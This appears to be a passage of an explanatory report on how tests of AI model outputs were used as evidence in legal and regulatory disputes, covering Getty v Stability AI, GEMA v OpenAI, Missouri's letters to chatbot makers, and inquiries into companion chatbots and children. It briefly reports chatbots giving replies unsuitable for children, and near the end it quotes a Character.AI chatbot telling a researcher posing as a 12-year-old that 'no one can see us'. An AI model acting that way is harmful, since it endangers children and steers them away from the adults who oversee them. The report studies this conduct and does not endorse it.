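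Getty's lawyers and an expert witness, Professor Farid, tested seven versions of the model. They used captions copied from Getty's website, the same captions reworded by ChatGPT, invented captions in Getty's style, and short prompts containing "news photo" or "vector art". The woman who wrote many of the prompts accepted that she only wanted to produce watermarks, and that ugly or ridiculous pictures would not have stopped her from using a prompt that produced them.

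The other expert, Professor Brox, accepted the experiments as "a proof of existence". The UK High Court ruled in November 2025 that showing a possibility "is not enough", and that Getty's prompts counted only if they resembled what real users typed. In Stability's sample of 10,000 real prompts, only one shared five or more consecutive words with a Getty caption, the common phrase "a flower in the middle of the desert". On Getty's own image generator, the comparable figure was about 15 in 10,000. The judge disregarded the caption prompts but kept the "news photo" and "vector art" ones because real people had used those phrases.

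The result depended on the version:

| Version | Getty's tests | Other evidence | Proved to have reached a real UK user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1.4 | Getty and iStock watermarks | Users' pictures and complaints, Stability's internal messages and its concession in court | Yes, both watermarks |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | Getty watermarks only | Users' pictures and complaints, Stability's concession | Yes, Getty watermark only |
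| XL and 1.6 | None in 2,600 attempts; four pictures in separate experiments | Messages showing that Stability removed watermarked pictures from the training data before releasing XL | No |

None of the users' pictures had been shown to come from the UK, but nobody suggested that the model worked differently there, so the judge was willing to infer what had happened to British users from what had happened to others. She called the evidence from the later versions "contrived and unrepresentative". She declined to infer that they shared the fault of the earlier ones, because Stability had worked to fix it and nobody had found a real case since.

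Stability ran 1,000 randomly selected user prompts four times each on several versions of its model and got no watermarks, even from version 1.4. Yet it had already conceded that watermarks from the first versions were "non-trivial". The experts agreed that Getty's prompts probably overstated how common watermarks were and that Stability's probably understated it. The judge gave Stability's result little weight.

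Getty could have sought better evidence from the more than 243 million pictures that Stability had stored from users of DreamStudio, its website for the model. Stability's lawyers said that transferring the pictures would take 472 hours and that storing them would be very expensive. Getty did not insist, even on a sample, whereas The Times fought for the logs it wanted. The judge ruled that Getty "cannot now complain" that the outcome might have been different.

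The judge in *Getty Images v Stability AI* found trademark infringement only for some versions of the model and some ways of using them, and nobody established how many pictures were affected (Orrick, *Pixels at Dawn*, 2025). She also rejected the argument that users alone were responsible for what the model produced. Reaching these findings took a three-week trial with evidence from 19 witnesses and two experts, according to Simmons & Simmons' article of the same name as the case.

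Stability had already blocked the prompts that produced the Stable Diffusion outputs at issue in one of Getty's copyright claims. Getty then dropped that claim without a ruling, because the block gave it most of what it could have won. Getty later got permission to appeal on a separate copyright question about the model itself, according to the UK High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*.

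### Song lyrics in Munich

A week after the Getty judgment, a court in Munich was much more willing to rely on outputs a claimant had obtained. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced. The headnotes to LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) state that a court can conclude that a model has memorized a work by comparing the original with the answer to a simple prompt.

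The question in GEMA's case was whether the lyrics were in the model. A long passage of lyrics is very unlikely to match by chance, so one close match is strong evidence, and GEMA did not need a sample of real conversations. Getty had to prove what had happened to Stability's users, which it could not do with its own experiments.

The Munich court also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the answers because OpenAI had chosen the training data and run the models. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* gives the court's explanation in English: "The outputs were generated by simple prompts." According to a summary by BananaIP, a company can lose control over an output if a user provokes it, but a simple prompt does not count as provocation.

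Under that rule, the tester's method affects both who is liable and how convincing the evidence is. A claimant who gets the lyrics by asking for them has a stronger case than one who spends an hour maneuvering the chatbot into producing them. But the rule comes from copyright law, and a court might view a distressed teenager's persistent prompting differently.

The Munich Regional Court's ruling against OpenAI is not final. Preiss and Hersey reported that OpenAI would appeal (*OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, 2025), and Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court (*GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*). The lower court found copying both inside the model and in its answers (Meese, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, 2025), so OpenAI could win on the model and still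 lose on the answers.

### Missouri's letters about a ranking of presidents

Officials can act on much weaker evidence than a court would accept. In July 2025 Missouri Attorney General Andrew Bailey sent letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because an advocacy group had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. In the letter to Microsoft, he said that three of the chatbots, including Microsoft's Copilot, had ranked Donald Trump last and one had refused to answer (Bailey, 2025). He suggested that Microsoft might be misleading Missouri consumers about its chatbot and might lose a federal immunity.

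The Missouri Attorney General's Office gave different results in its letter and its press release. The press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, names ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini as the three chatbots that ranked Trump last. If that is right, the office accused Microsoft in the letter of something Copilot had not done. Anyone in the office could have checked by rereading the group's article or putting the question to Copilot.

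The test would be weak evidence even if the results were correct. It consisted of one question, and neither document mentions repeated runs or a comparison on another subject. If the five chatbots that answered had ranked the presidents at random, there would be a 29% chance that at least three put the same president last. A ranking from best to worst also has no agreed right answer. The letter cited Trump's support for Israel and Jewish relatives. The chatbots cited the word "shylock" and the white nationalist Nick Fuentes, according to The Forward's *After AI chatbots rank Trump low on antisemitism, Missouri's top lawyer threatens*.

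This justified asking the companies how their chatbots handle political questions, but it was a poor basis for demanding all documents about the design choices behind the answer or for calling the results "openly biased". The letter asked for voluntary compliance, but a company could reasonably feel threatened by a request from an official with the power to sue. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* described the letters as pressure on chatbot makers to censor criticism of the president.

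### Inquiries into chatbots and children

Regulators have relied on tests more carefully in some cases involving children. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data. It cited press reports and tests in which the app gave replies unsuitable for children. It also found that the app had no age check. An investigator can confirm this by signing up, without measuring how often the chatbot misbehaves. When the authority fined the company €5 million in 2025, it relied on the missing age check and breaches of privacy law rather than a failure rate.

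In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. The orders came within weeks of CCDH's test of ChatGPT and Reuters' report on Meta's internal rules, although the timing doesn't prove that either prompted them. The commission used its power to study an industry, so it did not have to show that anyone had broken the law. It asked for the companies' own tests and complaint records, which outside testers cannot get.

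State investigators can also pose as children. Before suing Meta, New Mexico's attorney general used decoy accounts on Facebook and Instagram that appeared to belong to children. The state then obtained internal documents through the lawsuit, and the jury that ruled against Meta in March 2026 heard far more evidence than the decoy accounts had produced.

CCDH's most recent test of ChatGPT shows what an investigator could add. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes how the group linked four accounts registered to 13-year-olds to parent accounts in October 2026, then waited at least a day before testing. The wait largely avoided OpenAI's earlier objection that linking can take several hours. The British and Irish parent accounts received an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, but the American and Canadian ones had received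 nothing at least five days after testing ended.

The test can't show why two parents received no alert. OpenAI uses software to pick out worrying conversations and human reviewers to decide whether to contact a parent. A regulator with the power to demand records could find out whether the software missed the American and Canadian conversations or a reviewer decided not to send an alert. It could also ask how many other flagged conversations led to no alert.

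### What had to be added to the tests

Tests contributed to all these disputes, but they settled very few of them alone.

| Dispute | What the test achieved | What else the decision needed |
|---|---|---|
| Havens | Helped to start the case | A real renter's account |
| GEMA | Proved that the model had memorized lyrics | Little beyond the original lyrics, though an appeal is pending |
| Getty | Showed which prompts produced watermarks | Real users' pictures, internal messages and concessions |
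| The New York Times | Supported the complaint | Logs of ordinary use; no final decision yet |
| Replika | Helped to justify an urgent order | A check of the sign-up process and the company's handling of data |
| Missouri | Prompted the letters | A repeated test with a clear standard for a wrong answer |

GEMA's outputs could support so much of its case because the court was deciding what the model contained. Evidence of what happened to customers has to come from the customers or their records. Victims can supply their own conversations, but evidence of what the company knew and how many people were affected usually has to come from its internal documents and logs.

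Those logs may be sold before anyone examines them. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Brinsa reports an opening bid of $10 million for a package that includes the app and its users' chats. A public filing in the bankruptcy quotes a Character.AI chatbot telling a researcher who posed as a 12-year-old that "no one can see us". The chats could show how many real children had similar conversations, so a regulator has good reason to ask the court to make any buyer preserve them, but those children also have good reason to want as few people as possible to read them.
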